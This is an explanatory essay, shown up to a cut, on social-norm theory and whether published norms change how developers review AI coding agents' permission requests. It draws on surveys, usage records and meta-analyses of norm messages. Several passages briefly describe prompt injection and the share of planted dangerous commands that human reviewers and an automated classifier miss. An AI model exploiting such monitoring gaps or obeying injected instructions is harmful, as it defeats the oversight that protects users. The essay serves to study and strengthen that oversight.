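# Do Published Norms Change How Engineers and Users Treat Risky AI Behaviour?

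## What is a norm, and what changes when it is made public?

A norm is a rule of conduct that a group upholds largely through its members' expectations of one another. *The Psychology of Normative Cognition*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines norms as the rules for what is appropriate, allowed, required or forbidden for a group's members, kept in place by social pressure and sanctions. Software engineers have long had norms about matters such as testing code before release. Engineers and users now have to work out new ones for AI agents, which act on a person's behalf, for example by running commands or editing files. Above all, they have to decide how much risky behaviour to let pass. Companies, professional bodies and employers try to influence those decisions by publishing norms in the form of safety commitments, codes of ethics, workplace standards, or just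 figures on what colleagues do or think.

### A permission request

A developer is working with Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic. Partway through a task, the agent stops and a box appears on her screen. In the example in Anthropic's documentation, the box shows a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command itself, and a question about whether to proceed. She can approve the command, approve it and not be asked again about commands of the same form, approve it and switch to a mode in which software does the checking, or refuse. Running tests is rarely harmful, but the next request, in much the same box, might be to delete a directory or send a file to an outside server. She can read each request or approve it unread, which saves a few seconds and usually does no harm.

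Some developers no longer see this box. Since 14 August, new sessions on several subscription plans have started in a mode where an automated classifier reviews each action, and the agent goes back to asking the developer for approval only after the classifier has repeatedly blocked it (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). Developers can still choose manual approval, so in choosing a mode they also decide how much to leave unchecked.

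Several kinds of norm apply when the box appears. A descriptive norm is what the developer believes her colleagues do with such requests. An injunctive norm is what she believes they approve or disapprove of. A personal norm is what she thinks is right, whatever others do or think. She might believe that nobody should run a command they have not read, even if everyone else on her team does so. A sanction is a penalty that someone imposes on her for breaking a norm, from a colleague's disapproval to a legal fine. A meta-norm governs how people respond to a breach, including whether a colleague who notices her approving requests unread should say something, and whether the team then thanks him or treats him as a nuisance.

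What people approve of and what they do can differ. A team may almost unanimously disapprove of giving approval without reading, while nearly everyone on it does so. In *The Rules We Live By*, the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri (2006) imagines a culture where many people have strong personal norms against corruption and the law forbids bribing officials, yet bribery is common and tolerated. She argues that knowing a man condemns corruption probably does not let us predict whether he will pay a bribe. We would also need to know which cues are present when he decides.

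### Attention and expectation

One answer to the question of cues is focus theory, which Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990) proposed in *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* after a series of experiments on littering. They argue that a norm guides conduct mainly when a person is paying attention to it, and that when a descriptive norm and an injunctive norm conflict, people follow whichever one they have in mind.

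The researchers began in a hospital car park. They either littered the floor heavily or cleaned it, left a handbill under the wiper of each car, and watched what 139 returning visitors did with the handbill. Some visitors had just seen a member of the research team drop a handbill, which drew their attention to the state of the floor. Of these, 54% littered when the floor was dirty and 6% when it was clean. When the team member only walked past, the figures were 32% and 14%. Seeing someone litter was therefore associated with more littering on a dirty floor and less on a clean one, which simple imitation would not explain. Neither shift was statistically significant on its own, but the difference between them was.

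On one windy day during the series, the litter blew against a wall, as if someone had swept it there, and hardly anyone added to it. Cialdini and his colleagues guessed that swept litter signals disapproval, so in a later experiment they swept the litter into piles. Among visitors whose attention they had drawn to the floor, 18% littered where the litter lay in piles and 45% where it lay scattered. Among visitors who had no such prompt, the rates were nearly the same (29% and 33%). A sign of disapproval can apparently deter people from breaking a norm even where many others have plainly broken it, provided they notice the sign at the time. If the same is true of the permission request, a policy that the developer read in her first week and has not thought of since will have little effect on her by the fortieth box of the afternoon.

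The general claim that attention to a norm matters has firmer support than its most striking demonstration. The 1990 experiments took place in public settings where, as Cialdini and colleagues acknowledged, nobody could check what visitors were attending to. *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* (Kallgren, Reno and Cialdini, 2000) reported three more experiments, with 552 adults, and again found that people followed the norm against littering only when something had focused them on it. An independent test with 1,798 participants (Bergquist, Blumenschein and colleagues, 2021) confirmed that people litter less in clean places than in littered ones, but it contradicted a more surprising result. In the original work, a single conspicuous piece of litter, a watermelon rind on an otherwise clean floor, had cut littering from 10.7% to 3.6%. In the new experiments, one piece of litter made people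 litter as much as a fully littered floor did. Cialdini and Jacobson (2021) replied in *The role of perceptual and decisional narrowing* that this finding fits badly with much other research on norms.

Attention alone cannot explain whether a developer follows a rule, since she may have it in mind and still decide that it does not bind her. Bicchieri's account deals with that decision. She defines a rule as a social norm in a population when enough people know that it exists and applies to the situation, and prefer to follow it on two conditions. They must believe that enough others follow it (empirical expectations) and that enough others expect them to follow it (normative expectations). Some people must also believe that those others may punish or reward them. How many others are "enough" varies from person to person. A rule can therefore be a norm even when nobody follows it, because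 everyone thinks the conditions are unmet.

Bicchieri tests whether a preference is conditional by asking what the person would do if the expectations no longer held. A developer who reads every request is following a social norm if she would stop on learning that all her colleagues had stopped, and a personal norm if she would continue.

Bicchieri reserves the term "social norm" for situations that mix conflicting interests with a chance of joint gain, and the permission request is plausibly one. Reading it takes the developer's own time, while a command that wipes a shared database hurts the whole team. In Bicchieri's two-person model, a norm follower in the developer's position would most prefer that both she and her colleague read, then that neither does, then that she skips while her colleague reads, and last that she reads alone. Someone with those preferences does not want to free-ride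 and will do what she believes her colleague is doing, so a change in that belief can change her conduct in either direction.

Colleagues can seldom tell whether an engineer read an agent's request before pressing yes. Bicchieri points out that norms about private behaviour can keep their public support while many people quietly break them, because those who comply only for fear of sanctions know that nobody will catch them. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents and found that only 20% said they logged or audited their agents' actions.

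### What publication can do

Publishing a norm can correct what people believe about one another. Bicchieri cites interviews with landlords in Oregon in the early 1970s, who all said they would let a flat to an unmarried couple but estimated that only half of other landlords would. If a newspaper had printed the true figure, each landlord would have learned that his view was common. Psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when most members of a group privately reject a practice but believe that most others accept it. An accurate survey is the obvious remedy, but it only works if people are mistaken about what others think. People who had overestimated their colleagues' disapproval will also learn from the same survey that they have less to worry about.

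Publication can also make a standard common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. If a manager tells ten developers one by one to read every request, each knows the rule but may wonder whether the other nine have heard it. A notice to the whole team removes that doubt. Similarly, a team using Claude Code can store its permission settings with the shared code, so that every developer receives the same rules, though Anthropic lets each of them customise their own. Common knowledge matters on Bicchieri's account because people comply partly when others expect them to. Colleagues can hardly expect a developer to follow a rule that they think she has never seen.

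Publishing a norm can also change the expected penalty for breaking it, which is roughly the chance that somebody notices multiplied by the severity of the consequences. A colleague who objects can point to a written standard, and customers, journalists and perhaps courts can point to a company's public commitment. But a document does not by itself make anyone more likely to notice a breach. If nobody can tell whether people read what they approve, a heavier penalty makes little difference because the chance of being caught is close to zero.

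The remaining effect tends to work against the publisher, because readers of a notice that criticises most of the team for approving requests unread also learn that doing so is normal. Anthropic, for example, has reported that users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, which it says suggests that many are clicking through by reflex. The company was arguing for its automated check, and most of those prompts were probably for safe commands. Still, a developer who reads every prompt could easily conclude that she is unusual. Cialdini and his colleagues saw this problem in their own results, and wrote that drawing attention to what most people do should help only in places that do not need much help.

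One notice can have several of these effects at once, and they need not push the same way.

### The same figure, two developers

A simplified decision rule shows how even a plain correction of beliefs can cut both ways. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not an estimate from data. Suppose that a developer approves a request unread whenever

*b* > *w* × *s*

where *b* is the benefit to her of not reading, *s* is the share of her colleagues who she believes disapprove, and *w* is the personal weight she gives to their disapproval. The right-hand side is the social cost as she perceives it. Developers A and B both have a weight of 20. Their team then publishes a survey in which 70% disapprove of unread approval, and both of them believe it.

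| | Benefit | Believed share before | Cost before | Choice before | Cost after (70%) | Choice after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 10 | 30% | 6 | approves unread | 14 | reads |
| Developer B | 15 | 80% | 16 | reads | 14 | approves unread |

Each developer has a tipping point at *b*/*w*, the believed share at which cost equals benefit. It is 50% for A and 75% for B. The survey changes a developer's conduct only if it moves her belief across her own tipping point. A third developer who shared A's old belief but gained 16 from not reading would revise her belief as much as A did, but would keep approving without reading. Someone who counted only how many of A and B read would find one before the survey and one after, and might report that publishing it had no effect, even though it changed what both of them did.

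The rule assumes a fixed weight for colleagues' disapproval, but if focus theory is right, the weight depends on whether a developer is thinking of her colleagues when the box appears. If she is not, the weight is near zero, and both A and B would approve unread whatever the survey found. The rule also has no term for what colleagues do, which Bicchieri treats as a separate condition, so it cannot show what would happen if the survey added that most of those who disapprove skip the reading themselves. A personal norm would be a further reason not to approve unread, and no survey would change it.

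### What would count as an effect

After reading the survey, Developer A may believe that 70% of her colleagues disapprove, rather than the 30% she had assumed. She may also say that she will read requests from now on, and she may actually read the next one. These are different outcomes, but many studies of norms measure only beliefs and stated intentions, which a questionnaire can capture in a few minutes. Littering research shows how measuring only beliefs can mislead. In a follow-up experiment by Bergquist and colleagues, people perceived a stronger descriptive norm against littering in a place with a single piece of litter than in a clean one, yet in the team's replications adding that piece had increased littering.

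It is hard to observe how people handle permission requests. Wu and colleagues asked developers how often they approve actions without close review, so their results are self-reported. The 97% figure is based on what users actually did, but an approval takes the same click whether or not the user read the command. Anthropic observed conduct more closely in a study with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which the testers refused 13.6% of the time. That percentage may not apply to ordinary work, because the testers knew that someone was evaluating them and were not working on their own projects, and the company had a product decision to defend. Researchers could still use this design to test directly how a published norm affects conduct. They would show half of a similar group a figure on what their colleagues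 disapprove of, then compare how often each half refused the dangerous command.

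## Which risky practices with AI are now normal among developers and users?

Most developers who use coding agents often let at least one type of action through without checking it closely, and most have heard of agents causing security or privacy problems. The evidence comes mainly from two 2026 surveys and the usage records of one company, Anthropic. All of it describes what developers do, and neither survey reports what they believe about their colleagues' approvals, so it is only indirect evidence of the descriptive norm.

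Using AI agents has become normal among developers. Wu and colleagues report that 31% of developers used them in the 2025 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and 59% in a smaller follow-up in April 2026. Anthropic says that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (2026) describes a questionnaire at a single software organisation in which 32 of 33 respondents said that their agent could edit files, run commands or open changes for review. Their answers do not show whether they let the agent do these things, or how closely they watched when they did.

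### What developers say they approve

Wu and colleagues surveyed developers about monitoring AI. They recruited them over five weeks in August and September, first through social media posts (mainly on LinkedIn) and referrals, then through Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in research. They paid $6 for each valid response, which may help explain why they kept only 203 of 583 submissions. Five respondents identified themselves as bots or language models. The largest group removed was 251 responses from people in the social media channel who had rushed through a survey meant to take 20 to 30 minutes. Near the end of the screening, the team also removed a response with a free-text answer that began "A strong survey response would be:". The filter may have removed some honest developers who answered quickly, and the remaining respondents are volunteers, 64% of them in the United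 States. However, the main results were in the same direction in both recruitment channels.

The questionnaire listed seven types of agent action and asked how often respondents approved each without close review. Sixty-four percent answered "often" or "very often" for at least one type. The shares for single types were much lower, from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or outside tools. Most respondents therefore often skipped close review for some type of action, but no single type had a majority. If a company published only the 64% figure, its developers could conclude that most of their peers often approve access to passwords without close review, when about one in five does.

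Developers who reviewed their agents' code carefully were not much more careful about approving the agents' actions. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Wu and colleagues point out that the two checks involve different work. A code reviewer examines something finished, usually as a diff (a display of the changed lines), and can return to it later. A developer approving an action has to predict its effects in the middle of a task, and the action may leave no trace in the code. Developers who habitually inspected diffs did look more closely at four of the seven types of action, but the long-established software engineering norm of reviewing code has not carried over by itself to approving actions.

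The freedom developers give an agent also seems to depend more on the developer than on the task. Respondents rated how much autonomy they gave their agents in 11 activities, such as testing, planning and security work. Differences between developers accounted for 27.6% of the variation in those ratings, and differences between activities for only 2.1%. This looks more like individual habit than a shared standard. However, the survey did not sample whole teams, so developers who work together may be more alike than the respondents were. Wu and colleagues recommend that teams agree on which actions an agent may take freely and which need approval.

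### Knowing about incidents

Developers in this survey who knew of problems with agents reported less careful review than those who did not. Some 73% knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, and 70% of them said they often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the 46 developers who reported no such knowledge. The 65 respondents who worked on safety-critical systems, where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm, also reported approving without close review more often than the rest for six of the seven types of action.

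The researchers questioned everyone only once, so they cannot tell whether knowing about incidents makes developers careless. Developers who approve requests unread may see more incidents because they cause more of them. Heavy users may also both hear about more incidents and receive more requests than they can read. To test this second explanation, Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long each person had used agents, and for how each person was recruited. Before the adjustment, the odds of often approving something without close review were about three times as high for developers who knew of an incident. Afterwards they were 2.8 times as high, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.3 to 5.8. Heavy use, as the survey measured it, therefore explains little of the gap, but the researchers did not measure how many requests each developer received or how busy they were.

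The researchers suggest that developers who know the risks may have shifted their attention from studying each request to watching the agent work and stopping it when it goes wrong, as 57% of the sample said they did. They also suggest that people may stop noticing a request they have seen many times. They present both as ideas for later studies to test.

The conclusion that awareness is not enough is tentative, because the survey shows only that awareness and careful approval do not go together, not that a warning would fail. The same developers might have been even more careless without hearing about incidents. Only an experiment that told a random half of a group about an incident could settle that.

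### What makes a developer read a request

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, looked more closely at the moment of decision. They interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August and built a questionnaire based on the interviews. Of the 115 people who completed it, 107 answered the questions about permissions. Nobody was paid, and most respondents came through the researchers' contacts and online communities, so people with strong feelings about permission requests may be over-represented.

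Developers do treat some requests as riskier than others. In the survey, 77% said they were more careful when an agent asked to write or delete data or to raise its own privileges, and 64% when a request was unexpected. Many also had fixed limits, with 62% saying they would never grant access to sensitive data and 56% saying the same of root access, which gives unrestricted control of a machine. Nearly everyone (98%) was more comfortable with requests only to read files.

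Other pressures have little to do with the request itself. Of the respondents, 57% were more willing to say yes when they trusted the tool or its vendor, and 32% watched less closely once an agent had proved reliable. Deadlines can lead people to skip review entirely. One interviewee said he had three hours to deliver something and read none of what the agent wrote, reasoning that he could test it later and ship it if it worked. Another worried about permissions at first, but the requests kept looking alike and after a while he "stopped caring". A third of respondents said they had become less careful over time, and Salerno and colleagues suspect the true share is higher.

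There is reason to suspect that developers overstate how carefully they read permission requests. 70% of the respondents said they paid close attention to them, yet Anthropic's paid testers refused only 13.6% of the planted dangerous commands they were shown. The numbers are not directly comparable, because the two groups were different people in different circumstances, but the gap is wide enough to cast doubt on self-reports. If developers do overstate their care, a survey that a company publishes to show that most of its engineers read their requests will make those engineers look more careful than they are.

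Salerno and colleagues also warn designers against treating repeated approval as a settled preference, since users may approve because they are tired or need to get on with their work. The same caution applies to inferring a norm from approval figures.

### What the usage records show

Company records avoid the problem of flattering self-reports, but they show only clicks and settings. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers interactive Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026. Users with fewer than 50 sessions automatically approved all of the agent's actions in about 20% of sessions. By around 750 sessions, they did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, on about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), compared with 5% for newcomers.

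Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, with new users checking each step in advance and experienced ones letting the agent work and stepping in when needed. Wu and colleagues offered the same explanation for developers who know about incidents. The Decoder, a technology news site, gave the change less weight, reporting that experienced users do not intervene much more often. Both descriptions fit the data, because the intervention rate nearly doubled but rose by only four percentage points.

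People seem to interrupt agents mostly to steer the work. Anthropic had its Claude model classify the reasons for 500,000 interruptions. In 32%, the person was supplying missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. None of the five most common reasons was specifically about danger. When Wu and colleagues asked developers why they stepped in, 65% named a misunderstood task or a wrong direction, and 34% named a risky or destructive command. Interruption is also a poor defence against a command that can wipe a directory before the user has time to react.

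The records also don't prove that experience makes people less cautious. Users who distrusted the agent may have quit long before reaching 750 sessions. Anthropic adds that manual approval was the default at the time, so part of the rise may come from people changing a setting that never suited them.

By June 2026, according to figures Anthropic published in August, a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission prompts. About 62% of users had used that mode or had told the agent to stop asking about shell commands. About half of those who used the command-line version had written a standing rule allowing certain commands, and many of these rules were far broader than they looked. For example, a rule that allows any Python command allows almost anything in practice, because a Python program can delete files or send them to another computer, yet a developer with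 such a rule may believe that she still controls what the agent does.

Users did, however, reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Plans may contain more to object to, but the contrast suggests that people push back when they have something they can judge. That would also fit the more careful approvals of the developers who inspected diffs.

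These habits matter to any employer whose policy requires a human to approve what agents do. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) argues that if approvals at banks and similar firms are a formality, the agent has more autonomy in practice than the policy states. It proposes measuring the approvals, for example by timing them, counting rejections and planting incorrect proposals to see whether reviewers notice.

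### Normalisation of deviance

Some observers think that the spread of approving AI actions without reading them follows a pattern seen in other disasters. The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the term "normalisation of deviance" in connection with the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints in the shuttle's booster rockets. On earlier flights, hot gas had damaged some of these seals, which were not designed to withstand it, but the shuttles had returned safely. Wright (2025) recounts in *Normalization of Deviance* that officials repeatedly approved further flights despite knowing of the problem.

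An organisation starts with a standard, and then something falls short of it without visible harm. People take the good outcome as evidence that the shortfall is tolerable, and next time they compare the risk with what they last accepted instead of with the original standard. After enough repetitions, the practice no longer feels like a departure, and newcomers learn it as the way things are done. Then conditions change, as they did when Challenger took off on an unusually cold morning and the rubber O-rings in its boosters were too stiff to seal well. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into the flight, and all seven crew members died.

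Johann Rehberger applied the idea to AI in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, an essay on his blog, Embrace The Red. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted its central argument that December in a post with the same title. Rehberger argues that language models do not reliably follow instructions, particularly when an attacker has hidden other instructions in a web page or file that the model reads (a technique called prompt injection). Companies nevertheless let the models' output trigger actions with real consequences. Usually nothing goes wrong, so they become less careful or drop human oversight because "it worked last time". In Rehberger's view, they are mistaking the absence of a successful attack for good security.

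A calculation with invented numbers shows why that mistake is easy to make. Suppose that one approval in every 10,000 leads to a disaster. A developer who approves 1,000 requests unread has about a 90% chance of seeing no disaster, and she could reasonably feel that her habit is safe. If 200 developers at her company do the same, they should expect about 20 disasters in total. About 180 of them will still have seen none, and if the developers compare experiences, most will confirm one another's impression that the habit is safe. The calculation also assumes that the risk stays constant. An attacker who learns what agents fall for can raise it without warning, just as the cold morning raised the risk of O-ring failure.

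### When automatic approval is reasonable

One weakness of the analogy is that deviance requires a standard to deviate from. A developer may let an agent run freely inside an isolated environment, such as a virtual machine that holds a copy of the code and has no connection to anything else. If the agent deletes everything there, the developer loses a few minutes. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82% said they were more willing to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment, and several interviewees relied on such environments to give agents more room. It would be a mistake to call this a breach, because these developers use the isolated environment as the safeguard instead of approval prompts. A company that published a norm against all automatic approval would be criticising some of its more careful engineers.

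It is unclear how much automatic approval happens in isolated environments. Anthropic's figure of one session in four does not separate isolated machines from developers' own laptops. If developers usually allowed automatic approval because they had already limited what the agent could do, those who gave it more autonomy should report more safeguards, such as restricted access. Wu and colleagues looked for that link in 110 comparisons and found no significant one. Their sample of 203 could have missed a weak link, but the result does not favour this explanation. The findings for the safety-critical group are also hard to reconcile with it, unless those developers had protections that the survey missed.

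Isolation can also be partial. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project, and found that it had changed others. An environment that protects the developer's files may still let data out through its internet connection.

Fatigue is a simpler explanation for much of this behaviour. Anthropic's testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. This decline happened within a single session, in an environment set up for the study, not on a project with its own history of tolerated shortcuts. Which explanation is right matters to anyone hoping to change conduct by publishing a norm. A team that has come to accept approving commands without reading them might reconsider when it learns that most of its members privately object, but a tired developer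 may already object and still miss the dangerous command.

The Challenger pattern fits best where a practice continues after the reason for it is gone. A developer might turn on automatic approval for a throwaway experiment, have no trouble for a month, and leave it on when she connects the agent to a live customer database. Some developers do adjust to the setting. Almost a third of Salerno and colleagues' respondents said they were more careful at work than on personal projects. To identify developers who don't adjust, researchers would have to follow the same people from one setting to another, which neither survey did.

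Many Claude Code plans now run a classifier by default, which gives developers an alternative to reading commands themselves or letting them run unchecked. Willison agrees that this is better than asking people to confirm every few steps, but notes that the classifier still missed 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's own test. It is defensible for a developer to stop reading commands because software now checks them, but there is little evidence yet on whether developers pay attention when the software is likely to fail.

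### Beyond software development

There is much less evidence about people who use agents outside programming. Anthropic sampled almost a million actions by agents that its customers had built. Nearly half were in software engineering, and no other field made up more than a few per cent. Some 73% of the actions appeared to have a human involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. However, Claude made those classifications from limited context, and the humans involved may be approving actions without checking them, as the programmers' records show.

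Office workers can also break their employer's rules by using an AI tool that the employer has forbidden or has not approved for confidential material. Neither the surveys of developers nor Anthropic's records show how common this is. A vendor can see what a user typed and approved, but usually not what the user's employer allows. Employers can ask their staff directly, but employees who hide their AI use from a manager have reason to hide it in a survey the manager sends. An anonymous survey by an outsider would give a better estimate, provided it distinguished people who knowingly broke a policy from people whose employer had none. Concealment also misleads employees about how many of their colleagues use AI. If half an office secretly uses a forbidden tool, each of those people may think that almost nobody else does.

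## Does telling people what others do or approve of change what they do?

Telling people what others do or approve of seems to change their behaviour very little on average, and perhaps not at all. The evidence comes mainly from health and the environment, where researchers have run many trials of these "norm messages". Experiments on norms and AI are rarer. The ones described below measured how much people would regret using AI, or whether they would obey an AI's rule in a game played for small sums.

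A typical health trial might invite some patients to a check-up with a letter that mentions how many people have already attended, send others the letter without that line, and compare how many in each group turn up. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the effectiveness of social norms messaging* (Papakonstantinou, Flecke and colleagues, 2025) pooled 89 such studies with 85,759 participants in developed countries. It found a small average benefit, which almost disappeared after correction for publication bias, the tendency of successful trials to be published more often than unsuccessful ones.

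The trials measured outcomes as different as vaccination and vegetable consumption, so the reviewers converted each result to a common unit, Cohen's *d*. This is the difference between the averages of the group that saw the message and the control group, divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much individuals vary). If *d* is 0, half of the people who saw the message do better than the control group's average. The health trials had an average *d* of 0.14, which puts about 56% of them above that average. After correction, the average *d* was 0.01, which puts almost exactly half above it.

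Anthropic's paid testers refused permission for 13.6% of the dangerous commands planted in their sessions. By a rough conversion, a norm message with an effect of 0.14 could raise that to about 17%, so testers would still approve five out of six dangerous commands. A message with an effect of 0.01 could raise it to about 13.8%.

### How missing trials inflate an average

Publication bias can make a useless message appear to work. Suppose, using invented numbers, that many teams test such a message, each with 50 people in the message group and 50 in the control group. Chance will produce a small difference between the groups in every trial, and at this size *d* has to reach about 0.4 to be statistically significant. If journals publish only the significant results in the message's favour, the published trials will show an average effect of about 0.47. With 1,000 people in each group, the threshold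 falls to about 0.09 and the published average to about 0.1. So when small trials report much larger effects than big ones, reviewers suspect that some small trials with disappointing results went unpublished.

Larger studies of climate-friendly behaviour have found smaller effects on average. *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change* (Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 144 results from 91 field studies that tried to change what households and individuals do without paying or compelling them. The average effect was 0.34 in studies with fewer than 100 people per group, 0.14 in those with 100 to 500, and 0.03 in those with more than 500.

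Both teams corrected for this with robust Bayesian meta-analysis, which combines two approaches. Selection models estimate how much more likely significant results were to be published than non-significant ones, and adjust the average effect for the results that seem to be missing. Regression models fit a line relating each study's effect to its margin of error, and use it to estimate what a study with no margin of error would find. The method then averages over many models, including some that assume no effect, and gives more weight to those that predicted the data well.

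For the climate studies, the correction reduced the average effect from 0.09 to zero. The data were about 64 times as likely if the true average was zero as if it was not. An earlier team analysed the same studies differently and reported an effect of 0.20.

One weakness of the correction is that small trials can have larger effects for reasons other than bias. A team with 80 volunteers can tailor its message and make sure everyone reads it, while a utility company writing to 50,000 households cannot. The regression models count this real difference as bias too. Hardaker and colleagues reran the analysis with selection models only to check how much this mattered. The average effect across all the climate studies was then 0.06, and the data no longer favoured either an effect or no effect.

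The result for norm messages depends less on the choice of method. Of the 144 climate results, 32 came from studies that compared people with others, for example by telling households how their energy use ranked against their neighbours'. The average effect in these results fell from 0.08 to 0.01 with the full method and to 0.02 with selection models alone, and the evidence moderately favoured no effect in both cases.

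The health review also has an unexplained result. When Papakonstantinou and colleagues kept only the trials with the soundest methods, the uncorrected average rose to 0.19, even though weak research usually exaggerates effects. They had also asked government contractors and research groups for unpublished trials, which should have supplied some of the missing results. Still, the corrected estimate has a 95% credible interval (the range that probably contains the true average, if the models are right) of 0.00 to 0.09, and even the top of that range is a very small effect.

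Like norm messages, nudges now look less effective than they first did. Nudges change how choices are presented but leave people free to choose. A 2022 meta-analysis put their average effect at 0.43, which the Center for Social Norms and Behavior Dynamics at the University of Pennsylvania called fairly large for social science, noting that some researchers found it implausible. According to Papakonstantinou and colleagues, a later analysis found that the evidence no longer supported the effect after correction for publication bias.

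### What an average near zero leaves open

An average can be close to zero because every message fails, or because some help and others do harm. Even after correction, the true effects in the health trials varied a good deal, with a standard deviation of about 0.17. If that spread follows a bell curve, roughly one message in eight has a worthwhile benefit (a *d* above 0.2) and one in nine does comparable harm. Papakonstantinou and colleagues compared types of message, means of delivery, health topics and audiences to see whether any could identify the successful messages in advance, but after correction none made a reliable difference.

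One of the largest effects, 0.99, came from an alcohol campaign that ran across a US state for 15 months. In most of the other trials, participants received a single message or feedback letter. Repetition may therefore matter, but one unusual campaign is not enough to show that it does.

A more basic problem is that researchers rarely checked whether participants were wrong about what others did or approved of. A correction can only work on people who hold the wrong belief, like Developer A in the earlier example. Only 10 of the 89 studies asked participants what they believed about others before giving them the message, and only 17 checked whether participants had taken the message in. The reviewers also left out student drinking, the problem for which campaigners first developed this approach, to correct students' beliefs about how much their peers drank. Sarah Flecke, one of the reviewers,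 said in the University of Innsbruck's *Health Campaigns* that policymakers should be cautious about expecting norm messages to work, but that the result does not mean they never do.

Doctors are the closest group in these trials to engineers, since they too make repeated professional judgements under time pressure. Thirteen of the studies involved healthcare professionals, and several sent letters comparing doctors' prescribing with that of their peers. The results were inconsistent:

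- In Sacarny's 2018 trial, with about 5,000 prescribers, the letters had an effect of 0.34 after up to two years.
- In Hallsworth's 2016 trial, with about 1,600 recipients, the effect was 0.19 after six months.
- Gold and colleagues wrote to general practices in England whose antibiotic prescribing was rising, and told them that 80% of practices had reduced or stabilised theirs. A year later the effect was 0.00.

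An earlier review, *How effective are social norms interventions in changing the clinical behaviours of healthcare workers?* (Tang, Rhodes and colleagues, 2021), was more encouraging about this group. Papakonstantinou and colleagues report that it found an effect of 0.11 on prescribing. The newer review included later trials that found no effect, and its corrected estimate for healthcare professionals did not differ from the overall average. Even an effect of 0.11 might make an email worth sending at a company with thousands of engineers, but it would be too small for the company to rely on the email as a safeguard.

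Almost all of this evidence concerns descriptive norms, or what others do, rather than injunctive norms, or what others approve of. In the health review, 79 studies told people what others do, six combined that with what others approve of, and only four tested approval by itself. A company that wants to publish the share of engineers who disapprove of unread approvals can therefore learn little from the health average. *Determinants of behaviour and their efficacy as targets of behavioural change interventions* (Albarracín, Fayaz-Farkhad and Granados Samayoa, 2024) compared many approaches using meta-analyses from several fields, and ranked descriptive norms above injunctive norms and material incentives above both.

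### Moral reminders and messages about trends

Reviews of moral reminders are more favourable. These reminders appeal to people's sense of right and wrong, and may do this by mentioning a norm. Frohly, Galbiati and colleagues drew on more than 400 studies in a January 2026 discussion paper and found an average effect of 0.24, measured in Hedges' *g*. This is Cohen's *d* with a small adjustment for sample size, so the figure is directly comparable with the others. It comes from a random-effects model, which allows the true effect to vary between studies but does not by itself correct for missing studies. It should therefore be compared with the health review's figure of 0.14, not 0.01.

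The remaining difference may come from what the reminders contained. Frohly and colleagues included messages about an action's consequences, and these worked particularly well. A notice describing how an agent deleted a customer's database would be such a message, and it need not mention what the reader's colleagues do.

In 12% of the studies, the reminder backfired to a statistically significant degree. If reminders had no effect, only about 2.5% of studies would show this by chance, so some of these failures are probably real. Messages about what others approve or disapprove of (injunctive norms) were more likely to backfire than other messages.

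The University of Groningen's *Moral appeals have a behavioral impact, especially when combined with social norms* (2026) reports a second meta-analysis, by Sylvia Xu and four colleagues, which found a small positive effect on behaviour and no condition in which the effect was negative. This does not contradict the 12% figure, which counts individual studies, because Xu's team averaged results for each type of appeal, and a type of appeal can help on average but fail badly in some places. The team also found that pushy language weakened appeals and that adding a norm such as "most others recycle" strengthened them. That norm is descriptive, so the finding does not conflict with the warning about injunctive messages.

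A company can truthfully tell people that most others do the right thing only where most do, and most developers in the survey by Wu and colleagues often skipped close review for at least one type of action. Where a practice is not yet common, a company might instead use a dynamic norm, a message that the practice is spreading. Regression to the Meat's *Burdens of proof for dynamic norms interventions* describes an experiment in which British participants read that 33% of people had taken steps to eat less meat, and that the figure had risen every year for five years. A company could similarly report that more of its engineers now restrict what their agents can do than did a year ago.

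Dynamic norms do not appear to change behaviour much more than ordinary ones do. *Unpacking Dynamic Norms* (Reintgen Kamphuisen, Bouman and van der Werff, 2026) combined 79 studies of environmental behaviour and found correlations of 0.03 to 0.10 between receiving a dynamic-norm message and behaving as it suggested, equivalent to a *d* of roughly 0.06 to 0.20. Regression to the Meat, a blog by a meta-analyst, also describes the effects on meat eating as small and mostly null.

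Messages that combined what people do with what they approve of worked better than those that only described behaviour, and messages describing change over a short period were more persuasive than those describing change over a long one. Messages about people in general also worked better than messages about specific groups, which counts against the common advice to tell people about colleagues like themselves. However, these are mostly comparisons between studies that differed in many other ways, so they are better treated as ideas to test than as rules for writing a notice.

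These reviews differ partly because they counted different things. The climate studies took place in the field, while the health review included people's stated intentions as well as their behaviour. Of the 89 health studies, 34 measured the outcome immediately after the message, so some of the effects they recorded may have been short-lived.

### Norms about using AI

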